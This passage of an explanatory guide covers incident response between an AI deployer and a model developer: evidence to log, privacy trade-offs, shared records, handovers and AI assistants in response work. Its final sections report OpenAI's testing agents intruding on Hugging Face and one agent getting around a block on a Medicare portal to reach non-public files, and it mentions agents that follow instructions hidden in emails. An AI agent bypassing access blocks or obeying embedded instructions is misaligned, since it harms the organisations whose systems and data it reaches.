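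The clerk's call most resembles the experiment in *Errors in after-hours phone consultations*, by Joffe, Turley and colleagues. Nurses in a simulated ward studied patient records and then telephoned doctors who were off site and did not know the patients. The doctor learned what was wrong, for example that a patient was confused, in 90% of calls, but learned the finding that explained it, such as a very low sodium level, in only 33%. Doctors acted on that finding in about half of the calls in which they heard it, or 16% of all the calls in which it mattered.

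The nurses had an SBAR form for about half of the cases, but it made no difference. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool*, which is a US government summary of the same experiment, confirms this. Doctors asked a question that might have revealed the explanatory finding in only 12% of the cases where the nurse had left it out.

The experiment also suggests why the clerk shouldn't open with her theory about Monday's edit. In one case, a patient had a persistent fever and the record mentioned two or three loose stools. Nothing else in the record supported a particular gut infection, but 78% of the doctors considered it, and only 31% considered any other hospital-acquired infection. An engineer who first hears "I changed the instructions" may likewise stop looking for a new model version.

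A form also does little if people don't use it as intended. *Can SBAR be implemented with high fidelity and does it improve communication* (Lo, Rotteau and Shojania, 2021) reviewed 28 controlled studies. According to McCarthy and colleagues' summary, people followed the format much better only in classrooms, and the improvement in clinics was small to moderate. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of hospital handovers, adds that the benefit depends on whether the receiver takes part and the caller conveys uncertainty that someone can act on, instead of just filling in a form.

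None of these studies involved AI or two separate companies, but they give the wholesaler a reason to use SBAR, since it costs almost nothing and the telephone results are the most encouraging. They don't justify relying on it alone. The developer should give its engineers a list of questions to ask every caller, starting with what changed and what the system can still reach. The engineer should then repeat the main facts back. In Joffe and colleagues' experiment, doctors who asked more about the patient's background also responded better to the problem, although this doesn't prove that asking led to the better responses.

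### The records to send next

An engineer can learn where to look from a good first message but needs records to find the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve telemetry fields that an AI system should log. The table groups them by what the engineer needs to find out.

| Evidence | Fields in the coalition's list | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | `model_name/version` | To check whether the errors began with a new release |
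| System instructions | None | To compare Monday's wording with Tuesday's |
| Inputs and raw outputs | `prompt_text`, `completion_text`, `retrieved_docs` | To see what the agent read and exactly what the model answered |
| Tool calls | `tool_calls` | To see which database field the agent tried to change, and to what value |
| Permissions | `identity` (which account acted, not what it was allowed to do) | To find out why the agent could change credit limits at all |
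| Configuration changes | None | To find changes to settings, tools or the database |
| Request identifiers | `trace_id/session_id` | To match the wholesaler's records with the developer's |
| Synchronised times | `timestamp` | To put events in the right order |
| Signs of unusual behaviour | `token_usage`, `latency_ms`, `confidence_score`, `drift_metrics` | To find other affected requests and see when the pattern changed |

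Because of these gaps, a wholesaler that built its log from the twelve fields alone would have no record of the clerk's Monday edit. Elsewhere in its framework, the coalition does ask companies to keep versions of system instructions and settings and to log authorisation events. The wholesaler should add the missing items to its log. It should also store both its own identifier for each answer and the one the developer's servers attach, because the developer may be unable to look up the wholesaler's.

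With complete records, the engineer can rule out possible causes one at a time. If the model's raw output named the address field but the credit limit changed in the database, the fault is probably in the tool. If the output named the credit limit, the engineer should check whether the email contained text that the agent could have mistaken for a command. If the email was ordinary, the most likely causes are the instructions and the model version.

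To test the version, the engineer can keep the instructions the same and run the email many times on both the old and new versions. Suppose the new version fails in nine of 200 runs and the old one in none of 200. If the two were equally unreliable, all nine failures would come from the new version only about once in 560 such tests. A single run of each would probably have shown no difference.

This kind of comparison can be misleading if the two companies' clocks disagree. Suppose the wholesaler's clock runs 90 seconds fast, and the developer changed a setting at 08:38:30. The first wrong change, logged at 08:39:12, seems to have followed 42 seconds later, but it really happened at 08:37:42, before the setting changed. The engineer could also easily look up the wrong request, because an agent that alters a record every two seconds makes 45 changes in 90 seconds. Both companies should synchronise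 their clocks to a standard time source. If they haven't, the clerk and the engineer can read out their system times during the call and note the difference.

### Why the original output matters

The raw output is the text as the model returned it, before the wholesaler's software shortened it or turned it into a database command. The Coalition for Secure AI calls it essential to keep this text because a rerun may give a different answer. A screenshot of the wrong credit limit proves that something went wrong, but not whether the model or the tool was responsible.

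Even the developer may be unable to recreate a fault. One of the three faults behind Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic suspected that the fault had also affected its Sonnet 4 model. It could not reproduce the fault there after a long investigation, but reversed the change suspected of causing it as a precaution. When a fault can't be reproduced, a saved answer may be the only direct evidence a customer has.

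Other containment steps, besides resetting an agent's memory, can also destroy this evidence. Deleting a suspicious email removes the input, and restoring the credit limits overwrites the wrong values. Going back to an older model version may leave nobody able to test the faulty one. When OpenAI rebuilt its software package store in July 2026, it erased the notes its agents had left one another.

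Some containment steps change the evidence less visibly. The coalition suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, as one way to contain a basic language model. If nobody records the old temperature, later tests will produce different answers from those that caused the trouble.

The wholesaler's copy should therefore include the agent's memory, any documents it retrieved, and the logs of the mail server and the customer database. Whoever makes the copy must do so before any repair, and should record the time and calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Either company can later recalculate the code to show that the file has not changed.

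The wholesaler may want to use an AI assistant to search the copied logs. The coalition warns that attackers can target such tools too and recommends running them in an isolated environment. If an instruction in a customer's email fooled the agent, an assistant that reads the same email may also follow it.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of September 17, 2025, shows how hard it can be to connect complaints with causes when engineers can't freely read the conversations. Three faults overlapped:

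| Fault | Began | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, rising from 0.8% of requests to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on all platforms by September 18 |
| Corrupted text | August 25 | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 |
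| Faulty word selection | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Anthropic reversed the change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12 |

About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding agent during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said on September 12 that it had identified the root causes, according to its customer status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

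The faults needed different evidence. A single saved answer with a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence would make the second fault obvious. An answer from the wrong server might look only a little worse than usual, so a request identifier could be more useful than the text. An engineer could use it to look up which server had answered without reading the conversation. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used identifiers this way.

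Because Anthropic's privacy controls restricted access to conversations, an engineer could know that someone had complained about worse answers but be unable to see them. Users could let engineers see a conversation by submitting it with the `/bug` command in the coding agent or the "thumbs down" button in the apps. Posting a complaint on a public forum didn't give engineers that access.

There are good reasons for such controls. People tell AI systems about their health, legal disputes and business plans, and often include details about others who never agreed to share them. If any complaint gave engineers the right to read a user's history, users would have to give up their privacy to get help. Without the controls, an intruder who stole an engineer's account could also read far more. The controls may also be part of why the wholesaler can send customers' emails to an outside company's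 model.

The controls also made the investigation harder, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time they added. It describes its reliance on tests with noisy results as the more fundamental problem. It also failed at first to connect a jump in complaints on August 29 with a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers. Looser controls might have sped up the diagnosis but would not have fixed the tests. Anthropic kept the controls and promised better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing privacy.

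### When the records can't leave

The wholesaler's records contain customers' names, addresses and credit limits, and data protection law may restrict what it can send to the developer. They also contain trade secrets, such as the prices the wholesaler offers its largest buyers. The developer has secrets too, including the AI system's built-in instructions, but it can tell the clerk whether those instructions changed on Tuesday morning without disclosing their wording.

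Short log retention is harder to fix, because deleted logs can't be shared. A company should keep its logs for at least as long as a fault might go unnoticed, plus the time it takes to request and copy them. Anthropic's first fault began on August 5. A customer that deleted its logs after 14 days and learned of the problem on August 29 would have had no logs from the first ten days.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that storage is limited and advises setting retention goals while designing the system. Small deployers rarely run out of space. If the wholesaler's agent handles 500 emails a day and each leaves 50 kilobytes of records, 90 days of logs take up about 2.25 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A better reason to limit retention is that an intruder could steal any emails still stored.

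Some contracts forbid the developer from keeping any prompts or answers once it has returned a result. This protects the wholesaler's customers, but the developer then can't look up what its model did on Tuesday. The two companies could agree that the developer will start keeping records when either declares an incident, but those records would cover only later requests, and there may be none if the clerk has already stopped the agent. The wholesaler's own log is therefore essential under such a contract.

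The companies can share sensitive records in several ways, each of which involves a trade-off. The comparison below is based on how the methods work, not on trials.

| Method | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| User-approved sharing | A user submits a particular conversation | Faults that nobody reports, and a reliable idea of how common a fault is |
| Redaction | The deployer removes or replaces sensitive details before sending a record | Details that may have triggered the fault, and the staff time to remove them |
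| Customer-held copy | The deployer keeps the full record and sends extracts on request | Speed, and the developer's chance to notice something it didn't think to ask for |
| Time-limited access | A named engineer can read the records for, say, 24 hours | Some privacy, since the engineer can't forget what they read, and access for questions that arise later |
| Analysis at the deployer's site | The developer sends a person or a program, and only the results leave | Time, and easy comparison with other customers' records |

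User-approved sharing works best for faults that affect many people. If 2% of affected users submit a conversation, a fault that affects 1,000 users produces about 20 examples, while one that affects 30 users has a 55% chance of producing none. At the wholesaler, it is also unclear whose approval counts. The clerk can press a feedback button, but the emails are about customers who have not been asked, so the wholesaler should decide beforehand which records she may submit.

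Redaction can remove the fault along with the personal data. Suppose a customer writes that he has moved to 5000 Mill Road, and the agent sets his credit limit to £5,000. If the clerk replaces the address with the word "ADDRESS", the engineer won't see where the number came from. The clerk should instead substitute a made-up address of the same form, such as 7000 Oak Lane, and use it consistently in the email, the output and the tool call. The wholesaler can then run the altered email several times on a test copy to check that the fault still appears. The clerk should also keep the original and remove any passwords or access keys from the version she sends, since logs sometimes contain them.

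A customer-held copy gives the wholesaler the most control, but also lets it decide what the developer sees. If the wholesaler suspects that its own instructions caused the damage, it may leave them out. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for a complete trace, the linked record of one task from the email to the database change, instead of selected lines. The engineer still has to look up the developer's server records, because the copy can't replace them.

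Analyzing evidence at the deployer's site works well when machines are disconnected or records may not leave the building. For example, the developer can send a program that compares Monday's tool calls with Tuesday's and reports only the number of changes to each field. The deployer should inspect that report before releasing it, since a summary can still reveal a customer's name. The developer may hesitate to install its best diagnostic tools on the deployer's machine, where others could copy them.

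It makes sense for the wholesaler to keep full logs for 90 days and send request identifiers with the first message, because the identifiers reveal almost nothing about customers. Within the hour, the clerk can send ten redacted traces for the engineer to compare, five with wrong limits and five from tasks that went well. If the traces don't reveal the cause, the wholesaler can give a named engineer access to the original records for a day and log which ones the engineer reads.

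## Keeping a shared understanding during the response

By the time the engineer has the wholesaler's traces, people at both companies are investigating the same fault. Even if they have all the evidence they need between them, they may still interfere with each other's work, because each side acts on what it thinks the other knows.

### Common ground

Psychologists use the term common ground for the knowledge that people can take for granted in one another. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compared coordination to a piano duet, in which the players must play the same piece and keep in time. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, applied the idea to teams and defined common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that support interdependent work. Common ground matters mainly because it lets people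 predict what the others will do. Endsley's three levels describe one person's understanding of a situation, whereas common ground also includes what each person can assume about the others' understanding.

Two people can hold the same belief and still lack common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who plan to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there and believe that they both expect this. Likewise, if the clerk and the engineer each know about the new model version but neither knows that the other does, one of them may not mention it because it seems too obvious.

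Klein and colleagues open with an exchange between two anaesthetists. The senior one returned to the operating theatre, looked at the monitors and said the patient was "nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The junior one replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic". The senior anaesthetist learned from this reply that the heart had earlier been beating too slowly. These few words were enough because the two had similar training and were looking at the same patient.

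The clerk and the engineer have never met, and they look at different screens. According to Klein and colleagues, people most need to know one another's roles, routines, skills, goals and "stance", the paper's term for things like how tired or rushed they are. The engineer may be helping three other customers, which the clerk would want to know before deciding how long to wait for an answer.

People also lose common ground during an incident as they see different data and interpret it differently. Klein and colleagues think that no procedure can prevent this completely, and they describe one kind of breakdown they saw repeatedly. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and keeps misreading what the other says and does until something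 happens that makes no sense.

In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, but he realised that a real leak would make the plane hard to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, because he was managing to keep the plane level, though with difficulty, and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. Asking the first officer about something he could observe, such as whether the plane was pulling to one side, would have confirmed the leak sooner.

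### Two meanings of "stopped"

Suppose the clerk revokes the agent's database account at 08:42 and tells the engineer the agent is stopped. She means it can't change any more records, but the engineer thinks she means the wholesaler has shut down the program. At 08:55 the engineer blocks the wholesaler's requests to the model as a precaution and tells her the agent is stopped at the developer's end too. The clerk concludes that nothing is left running.

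The program is still running on the wholesaler's server, where it has saved 60 changes that the database rejected. At 09:20 a colleague needs to restore the credit limits. The agent's account is the quickest one to use, so the clerk switches it back on. The program then retries the 60 changes and completes them all in two minutes.

Everything they said was true, but each believed the other had dealt with the program, so neither asked about it. Klein and colleagues describe a real case in which a speaker nearly left for a conference in Vienna without his exercise materials because one colleague took "the presentation" to mean slides and handouts, while another took it to mean only the slide file.

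To be safe, anyone reporting a stop should name the part they stopped, the time, and the check that confirmed it, rather than just saying "stopped."

| What someone did | What can still happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked the agent's database account | The program keeps running and may save changes to try later | Attempt a harmless change from that account, which should fail |
| Blocked requests to the model | The program can carry out instructions it has already received | Send a test request, which should return an error |
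| Ended the agent's program | A scheduled task may start it again | Look for the program on the server, and look again ten minutes later |
| Withdrew the new model version | The agent carries on with the old one | Read the version attached to the next answer |

### One live record

Both companies should write in one record that everyone involved can open. It should have separate sections for observations, hypotheses, decisions and open questions, because an explanation repeated often enough on a call starts to sound like a fact.

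An observation is something a person saw, with the time and place. "Credit limits are wrong" is too vague, but "12 wrong limits, the first at 08:39:12 in the database log" lets the engineer look for the same moment in the developer's records. A hypothesis should come with a result that would count against it. A decision needs the name of the person who made it, the reason, and later the evidence that it worked. An open question needs an owner and a deadline for answering it.

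People should cross out entries that turn out to be wrong instead of deleting them, so that anyone who acted on the old version can see what changed. They should leave customers' details out of the entries, since request identifiers are enough to find the original records.

Below is how the wholesaler's record might look on Tuesday, counting from 08:40, when the clerk first noticed the fault.

| | Minute 10 (08:50) | Minute 30 (09:10) | Minute 60 (09:40) |
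|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 12 wrong credit limits found; count not finished. Test change from the agent's account failed at 08:46. Program still running and can read the mailbox. | Database log shows 71 wrong limits, the last at 08:41:58. Developer moved the account to a new model version at 06:00. | Agent handled no emails between 06:00 and 08:39. Five failed emails, each run 20 times on a test copy: new version wrong in 61 of 100 runs, old version in none. |
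| Hypotheses | Monday's edit to the instructions caused it. Not tested. | Monday's edit, or the new version. Correct work between 06:00 and 08:39 would count against the version. | New version is at least part of the cause. Monday's edit alone is not enough, but may contribute. |
| Decisions | 08:42, clerk: revoke the agent's database account, to protect the limits. | 09:02, wholesaler's lead: end the program, after copying its logs. Confirmed off at 09:04. Staff correct addresses by hand. | 09:15, wholesaler's lead: restore the limits from a staff account, after copying the damaged records. 44 of 71 done. |
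| Open questions | Did the version, default settings or built-in instructions change? Engineer, by 09:00. | Did the agent work properly between 06:00 and 08:39? Clerk, by 09:25. Do other customers report this? Engineer, by 09:30. | Does the new version fail with Friday's instructions? Engineer, by 10:00. Will the developer withdraw the version? Developer's lead, by 10:00. No answer yet about other customers. |

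At minute 30, two and a half hours of correct work would have been good evidence that the new version was harmless, but the clerk checked and found that the agent had done no work in that time. The test at minute 60 ran both versions with Monday's edited instructions. The old version made no mistakes, so the edit can't be the whole cause, but the new version might fail only with the edited instructions. Someone who heard only that "it's the new version" would probably skip the remaining test.

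The answer to the engineer's question about other customers is ten minutes overdue. People on a busy call could easily forget the question, but the answer affects whether the developer should withdraw the version from everyone.

### Updates, read-backs and relays

Responders should give updates at fixed times, perhaps every 15 minutes for the first hour and every 30 minutes after that. Each update should cover what has changed, what people will do next and when the next update will come. Responders should send it even if nothing has changed. Klein and colleagues point out that when people share a routine, they can learn something from a missing action. If the developer always posts at quarter past and then misses an update, the clerk knows within minutes that something is wrong with the developer or the link.

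Scheduling updates at fixed times also reduces interruptions for the people doing the repair. Suppose six managers each ask for news twice an hour and each answer takes three minutes. The responders then spend 36 minutes of every hour answering, whereas four scheduled three-minute updates would take 12. Interruptions can also be dangerous. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents to which interruptions contributed, for example when air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist and the pilots then missed critical steps.

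Anyone who learns that an agent can write to the database again, that an attempt to stop it has failed, that people are in danger, or that someone has decided to leave the response should interrupt immediately instead of waiting for the next update. An agent that alters a record every two seconds alters 450 in 15 minutes.

When one side asks the other to do something, the listener should repeat the instruction back, because a reply of "got it" confirms only that the message arrived. Klein and colleagues describe four successive steps: the recipient notices a message, takes in its contents, understands it and acts on it. Someone who has acted on a message has almost certainly read it, but people can receive a message without understanding it.

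Even a full read-back can miss a misunderstanding, and Klein and colleagues doubt that the practice is generally effective. The colleague who sent only the slides to the speaker could have repeated "I have sent the presentation", and nobody would have noticed the mistake. They think explaining the purpose would have worked better, which was to give the same session in Vienna as before. The engineer might therefore say, "Please end the agent's program, because it may be saving changes to try later." The clerk can answer in her own words, "I will end the program on our server and check that no saved changes are left." If she had planned only to close the program's window on her screen, answering in her own words would let them both notice the mistake.

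Each company should choose one person to relay information to the other, preferably someone who isn't also diagnosing the fault. This person adds new facts to the record, follows up on overdue questions and briefs people who join late. Without this arrangement, three people at the wholesaler might ask the engineer the same question and get slightly different answers.

People who relay messages shouldn't make agreements on others' behalf. In an example that Klein and colleagues borrow, Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party. If a friend arranges this for them, Bob can't be sure that Alice agreed, and he may give up when she turns down an unexpected side street. The two companies' leads should therefore talk directly before a restart or any other step that needs both of them.

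### Whether to put everyone on one call

Companies often try to keep everyone's beliefs aligned during an incident by putting them all on a single call, which can slow the work down. Laura Maguire, who studied software incidents at Ohio State University, explained why in ACM Queue in 2019. She drew on observations of critical events, post-mortems from online services, and earlier research on coordination, some of it done at NASA. She doesn't state how many incidents she examined or how she chose them, so the article is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do.

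The incident she opens with began when users of an online service saw errors at 9:22 one morning. Within seven minutes, responders had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten responders were at work and had contacted 4,700 users through a community channel and asked the support teams of three other services for help. Anyone who joined then needed to know which five explanations had been ruled out.

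To bring in another expert, somebody has to work out which skill is missing, find a person who has it, wait for a reply, grant access to the tools and explain what has happened so far. Nobody notices this work in a calm period, but in a severe incident it can overload people who are already busy. Newcomers to an audio call also interrupt the diagnosis by asking for a briefing. If eight people join in the first half hour and each briefing takes three minutes, briefings take up 24 of those 30 minutes.

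Responders cope by moving the difficult work to private side channels. Maguire saw this repeatedly, and found that companies often treated it afterwards as a breach of procedure and tried to forbid it. She thinks companies should allow these smaller groups and make sure everyone else hears about their progress, because people form side channels when the main one takes too much effort to use. She also found that an incident commander can become a bottleneck when an incident stops being routine, since following the technical details and directing everybody each take one person's full attention.

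Separate work can fail too. In the Google Kubernetes Engine incident, the first responders investigated on their own for two hours without finding the cause. Maguire's article is evidence against inviting everyone to a call by default, but it doesn't show how many people a call should have, because it doesn't compare incidents run on one call with incidents run in small groups.

The wholesaler could keep a small call for the two leads and the two relays. The engineers testing the model and the staff restoring records would work in separate groups and report at the fixed times. Others could follow the record or listen to the call without speaking. Maguire describes how NASA's mission control let off-duty staff listen in during critical events of the space shuttle programme, so they were up to date when needed.

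A chat log preserves everything, but it is a poor substitute for the record because, as Maguire notes, a newcomer has to scroll through it to find the decisions and the explanations still under consideration. The experts with the rarest skills often join late, when there is least time to read it.

### Deepwater Horizon and data that nobody watched

The developer may also have a live data link to the wholesaler's system, and both companies may assume that the link keeps the developer informed. The same assumption proved wrong on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig, causing explosions that killed 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Sperry Drilling provided a mudlogger, a specialist who monitored the well's readings as a second check.

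Sperry's system sent readings to shore until the first explosion. BP staff could see them in their Houston offices, over a secure internet connection, and in an operations room with screens for this rig. But BP typically used such rooms for meetings, and the data were "not ever monitored" there, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* of the national commission that investigated the spill. BP and its partners appear to have used the live data to study geology rather than to watch for a blowout.

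National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) similarly found that nobody in authority ashore appears to have been required to review the critical test results and give the rig an opinion before work continued. On the day of the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test as a success. Nobody on the rig called ashore about the odd readings, although BP's staff had called the day before about a different problem. Both companies expected people to call if they needed help, but the crew thought the test had gone well.

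Monitoring the rig from Houston would have been hard. Only some of the rig's data went ashore, without the video or the one flow sensor that could register fluid going overboard. The rig was also doing several jobs at once, which disturbed the readings. The mudlogger sat one flight of stairs from the drillers and had far more data than Houston did. Yet Hopkins recounts in *The failure of monitoring* that the mudlogger saw no sign of trouble in the 48 minutes between when BP estimates the well began to flow and when mud reached the deck. The drilling crew had repeatedly failed to tell him about activities that affected his readings.

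Some of the evidence could have been visible ashore. At 9:30 p.m. the crew noticed something odd and shut off the pumps. Pressure in the drill pipe then rose over about ten minutes with the pumps off, and Sperry's system collected that reading. The commission's lawyers thought the rise would have alarmed a skilled observer. Transocean's investigator called it a confusing signal that took months to explain. The crew discussed the anomaly without consulting the mudlogger or BP's representative on the rig, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

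A data link between a developer and a deployer needs a named person to watch it at stated hours, and a list of readings that person must call about. The deployer must tell them about anything that will disturb the data, such as a large import of old emails. If nobody will be watching, the contract should state this clearly. Otherwise the on-site operator may take the developer's silence to mean that an expert has checked the data and found nothing wrong.

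Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well, sent a message to the rig whenever it received a command. It had no sensors to confirm that it had carried out the command, for example that a valve had moved or a pipe had been cut. Similarly, when an agent's control panel shows "stop requested", the clerk can't be sure that the agent has stopped.

### Handing over between shifts and time zones

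If the incident lasts into the evening, the people who understand it will go home. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami on which the reason for a plan was lost as the plan passed from one group to another. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms on the route, gave the captain a new one and explained why. The first air traffic control centre approved the change, and the dispatcher turned to the roughly 30 other planes he was handling. The next centre rejected the change and put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms, and the dispatcher never learned of the reversal. The plane had to circle south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and then flew through them.

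The second centre knew the route but not the reason for it. A handover note that reads "agent's database account off" also leaves out the reason. The night shift can see what would go wrong if the note reads "Account off because the program may still hold saved changes; do not turn it on until someone has cleared them." The note should also list the explanations the team has ruled out, how it ruled them out, and what it has promised the other company. The person going off shift should be available by phone for a stated time.

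McCarthy and colleagues had more confidence in the hospital handover format I-PASS than in SBAR. I-PASS came with staff training, so a company that copies only the form shouldn't expect the same benefit. Clinicians in one hospital also share training and can go and look at the patient, while an engineer in California who takes over from one in London may never see the wholesaler's database.

The receiver's closing summary is the easiest part of I-PASS to adopt. The incoming engineer could explain the current state, what they will do first, and what would make them wake somebody up. If the summary leaves out the saved changes, the outgoing engineer can correct it immediately.

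Small losses add up over several shifts. If each handover loses one fact in 20, about one in seven is lost after three handovers. The live record limits this because the third shift can read what the first one wrote. The two companies should also avoid changing shifts at the same time. If the developer hands over at 18:00 and the wholesaler at 19:00, somebody on the call always remembers the previous hour. Each company should tell the other the new person's name and get an acknowledgement, because a clerk who doesn't know about the change may keep sending messages to someone who has gone off shift.

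### AI assistants in the response

Responders increasingly ask AI models to help them investigate. Alex Palcuie describes doing this at Anthropic, where he works on keeping Claude running, in the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He says Claude cannot fix itself, but he finds it much faster than any person at searching logs and measurements.

On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models was returning errors. Claude traced them to a bug triggered by requests with exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts had sent those requests. These were part of a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie admits that he would have reported a bug and looked no further.

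Claude is less reliable at working out why something happened. Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same text again. When a server loses its cache, it has to redo that work, and Palcuie's graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time he showed Claude such a graph, it blamed a rise in demand and recommended adding servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He can write the right answer into its instructions, but this doesn't help with the next misleading pattern. He warns that the wrong explanation would immediately convince a new colleague.

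The live record can help by separating observations, hypotheses and decisions. "Requests doubled at 14:05" is an observation, while "demand has grown" is a hypothesis. Somebody can test it by counting the requests that customers sent, because a lost cache could increase the requests reaching the servers behind it but wouldn't by itself make customers send more. An assistant could add observations, each with a link to the data, and suggest hypotheses under its own name, but people should enter the decisions.

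Another team at Anthropic has made Claude the first responder when the team's software tests and builds fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it has named the cause within four minutes. The article promotes a product, and although it acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong, it doesn't state how often the first analysis was right. Fourteen minutes may be quick for a diagnosis, but the wholesaler's agent could alter 420 records in that time, so the clerk should cut the agent's access without waiting for an assistant's opinion.

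Palcuie hopes that models will eventually handle routine fixes, such as rolling back a release, so that engineers can work on prevention. But he doesn't yet trust them with incident response, and his cache example supports giving an assistant read-only access for now. A wrong diagnosis from a read-only assistant wastes people's time, but an assistant that could act on it might add servers and leave the cache broken. PlatformCon's *LLM copilots for SRE* (2026) argues for strict limits on privileges and for human checks, because a model might invent facts or gain access it shouldn't have. At the wholesaler, an assistant with permission to repair records could overwrite the evidence, or obey an instruction hidden in the email it was examining.

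Read-only access can slow a response because people take time to approve each step. Anthropic offers a kit for setting up a read-only Claude in an incident channel, but the engineer who built the company's system also runs a separate agent with his own permissions. That agent can gradually turn new features on or off while it monitors for problems. Letting an agent make changes is sensible if the permitted action is narrow and easy to reverse. At the wholesaler, an assistant could reasonably be allowed to pause the agent, but not to restart it or edit credit limits.

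Even with read-only access, an assistant can find passwords in a log and repeat them in a channel that both companies read, so it should work on copies with the secrets removed. More assistants also mean more to read. Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity* (2026) compares running many coding agents to running too many threads on a computer, where the work of managing them eventually outweighs what they add. If each company runs five assistants and every assistant posts a theory every ten minutes, people have 60 theories an hour to check. One assistant per company is enough to start with, and the relay should decide which of its findings go to the other company.

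Palcuie considers shift handovers probably Claude's simplest success. His colleagues record what they do in a shared channel as they work, and Claude condenses the 200 to 400 messages of a London day into a paragraph with links. The summary can't include a phone call that nobody noted. For post-mortem reports, his team tells Claude to leave a marked task for a person wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the report as official until people have resolved every task. The same rule would suit handover notes, with the outgoing responder checking the summary before the incoming one repeats it back.

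Palcuie also worries that engineers who let Claude handle the easy incidents won't be ready for the hard ones. Experienced responders recognise a lost cache because they have seen it many times, and a newcomer who only approves suggestions may never learn to doubt them. The wholesaler and its developer could switch the assistant off for some of their exercises. This would also show them whether they can manage when the assistant and the agent fail together.

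## Notifying affected organisations and authorities

The wholesaler and its developer at least know that they are investigating the same fault. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated one end of an intrusion for several days, and even spoke to each other, without realising that they were investigating the same incident.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

In its notice of July 16, Hugging Face distinguished what it knew from what it didn't. It reported that someone had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and it didn't know which AI model the intruder's agents used. It asked users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, gave an address for questions, and said it had told the police.

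The notice also said that the agents appeared to run on software made for security research. OpenAI was running hacking tests with agents at the time. But when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so only as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.)

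The companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The agents had kept the credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation, the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's software package store.

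The hostname would probably have connected the inquiries fastest. OpenAI's staff could have recognised the name of their own server immediately, whereas before July 19 they would have had to search their records for the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face's notice didn't mention the hostname, and neither company's account gives the date Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face had the hostname by July 17, it could have asked OpenAI about it in their first conversation. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI's tests were still running, and the agents did not read OpenAI's 956 stored secrets until July 19.

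Hugging Face had good reasons not to publish such details. The intruder could have learned from them what the defenders knew, and the Organization 1 account belonged to an outsider whose password had leaked. A private exchange avoids both problems. Two companies can compare stolen credentials without revealing them by calculating a checksum of each one and comparing the checksums. This is safe for long random credentials, because nobody can work backwards from the checksum. It protects hostnames poorly, because an outsider can guess likely names and test them. A company should therefore share hostnames only with someone whose identity it has checked.

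When a developer hears that an unidentified AI agent has attacked someone, it should search its own outgoing traffic for connections to the victim before calling them. On the call, it should ask about its own data, as any customer could. It should also ask which outside servers and accounts the victim saw, because only the developer can recognise its own servers among them.

### The Medicare portal

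OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government website in June. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme, and an agent was using it to research medical spending. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age, which published *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

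The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case on November 23. The dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (still June 18 in the US) | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
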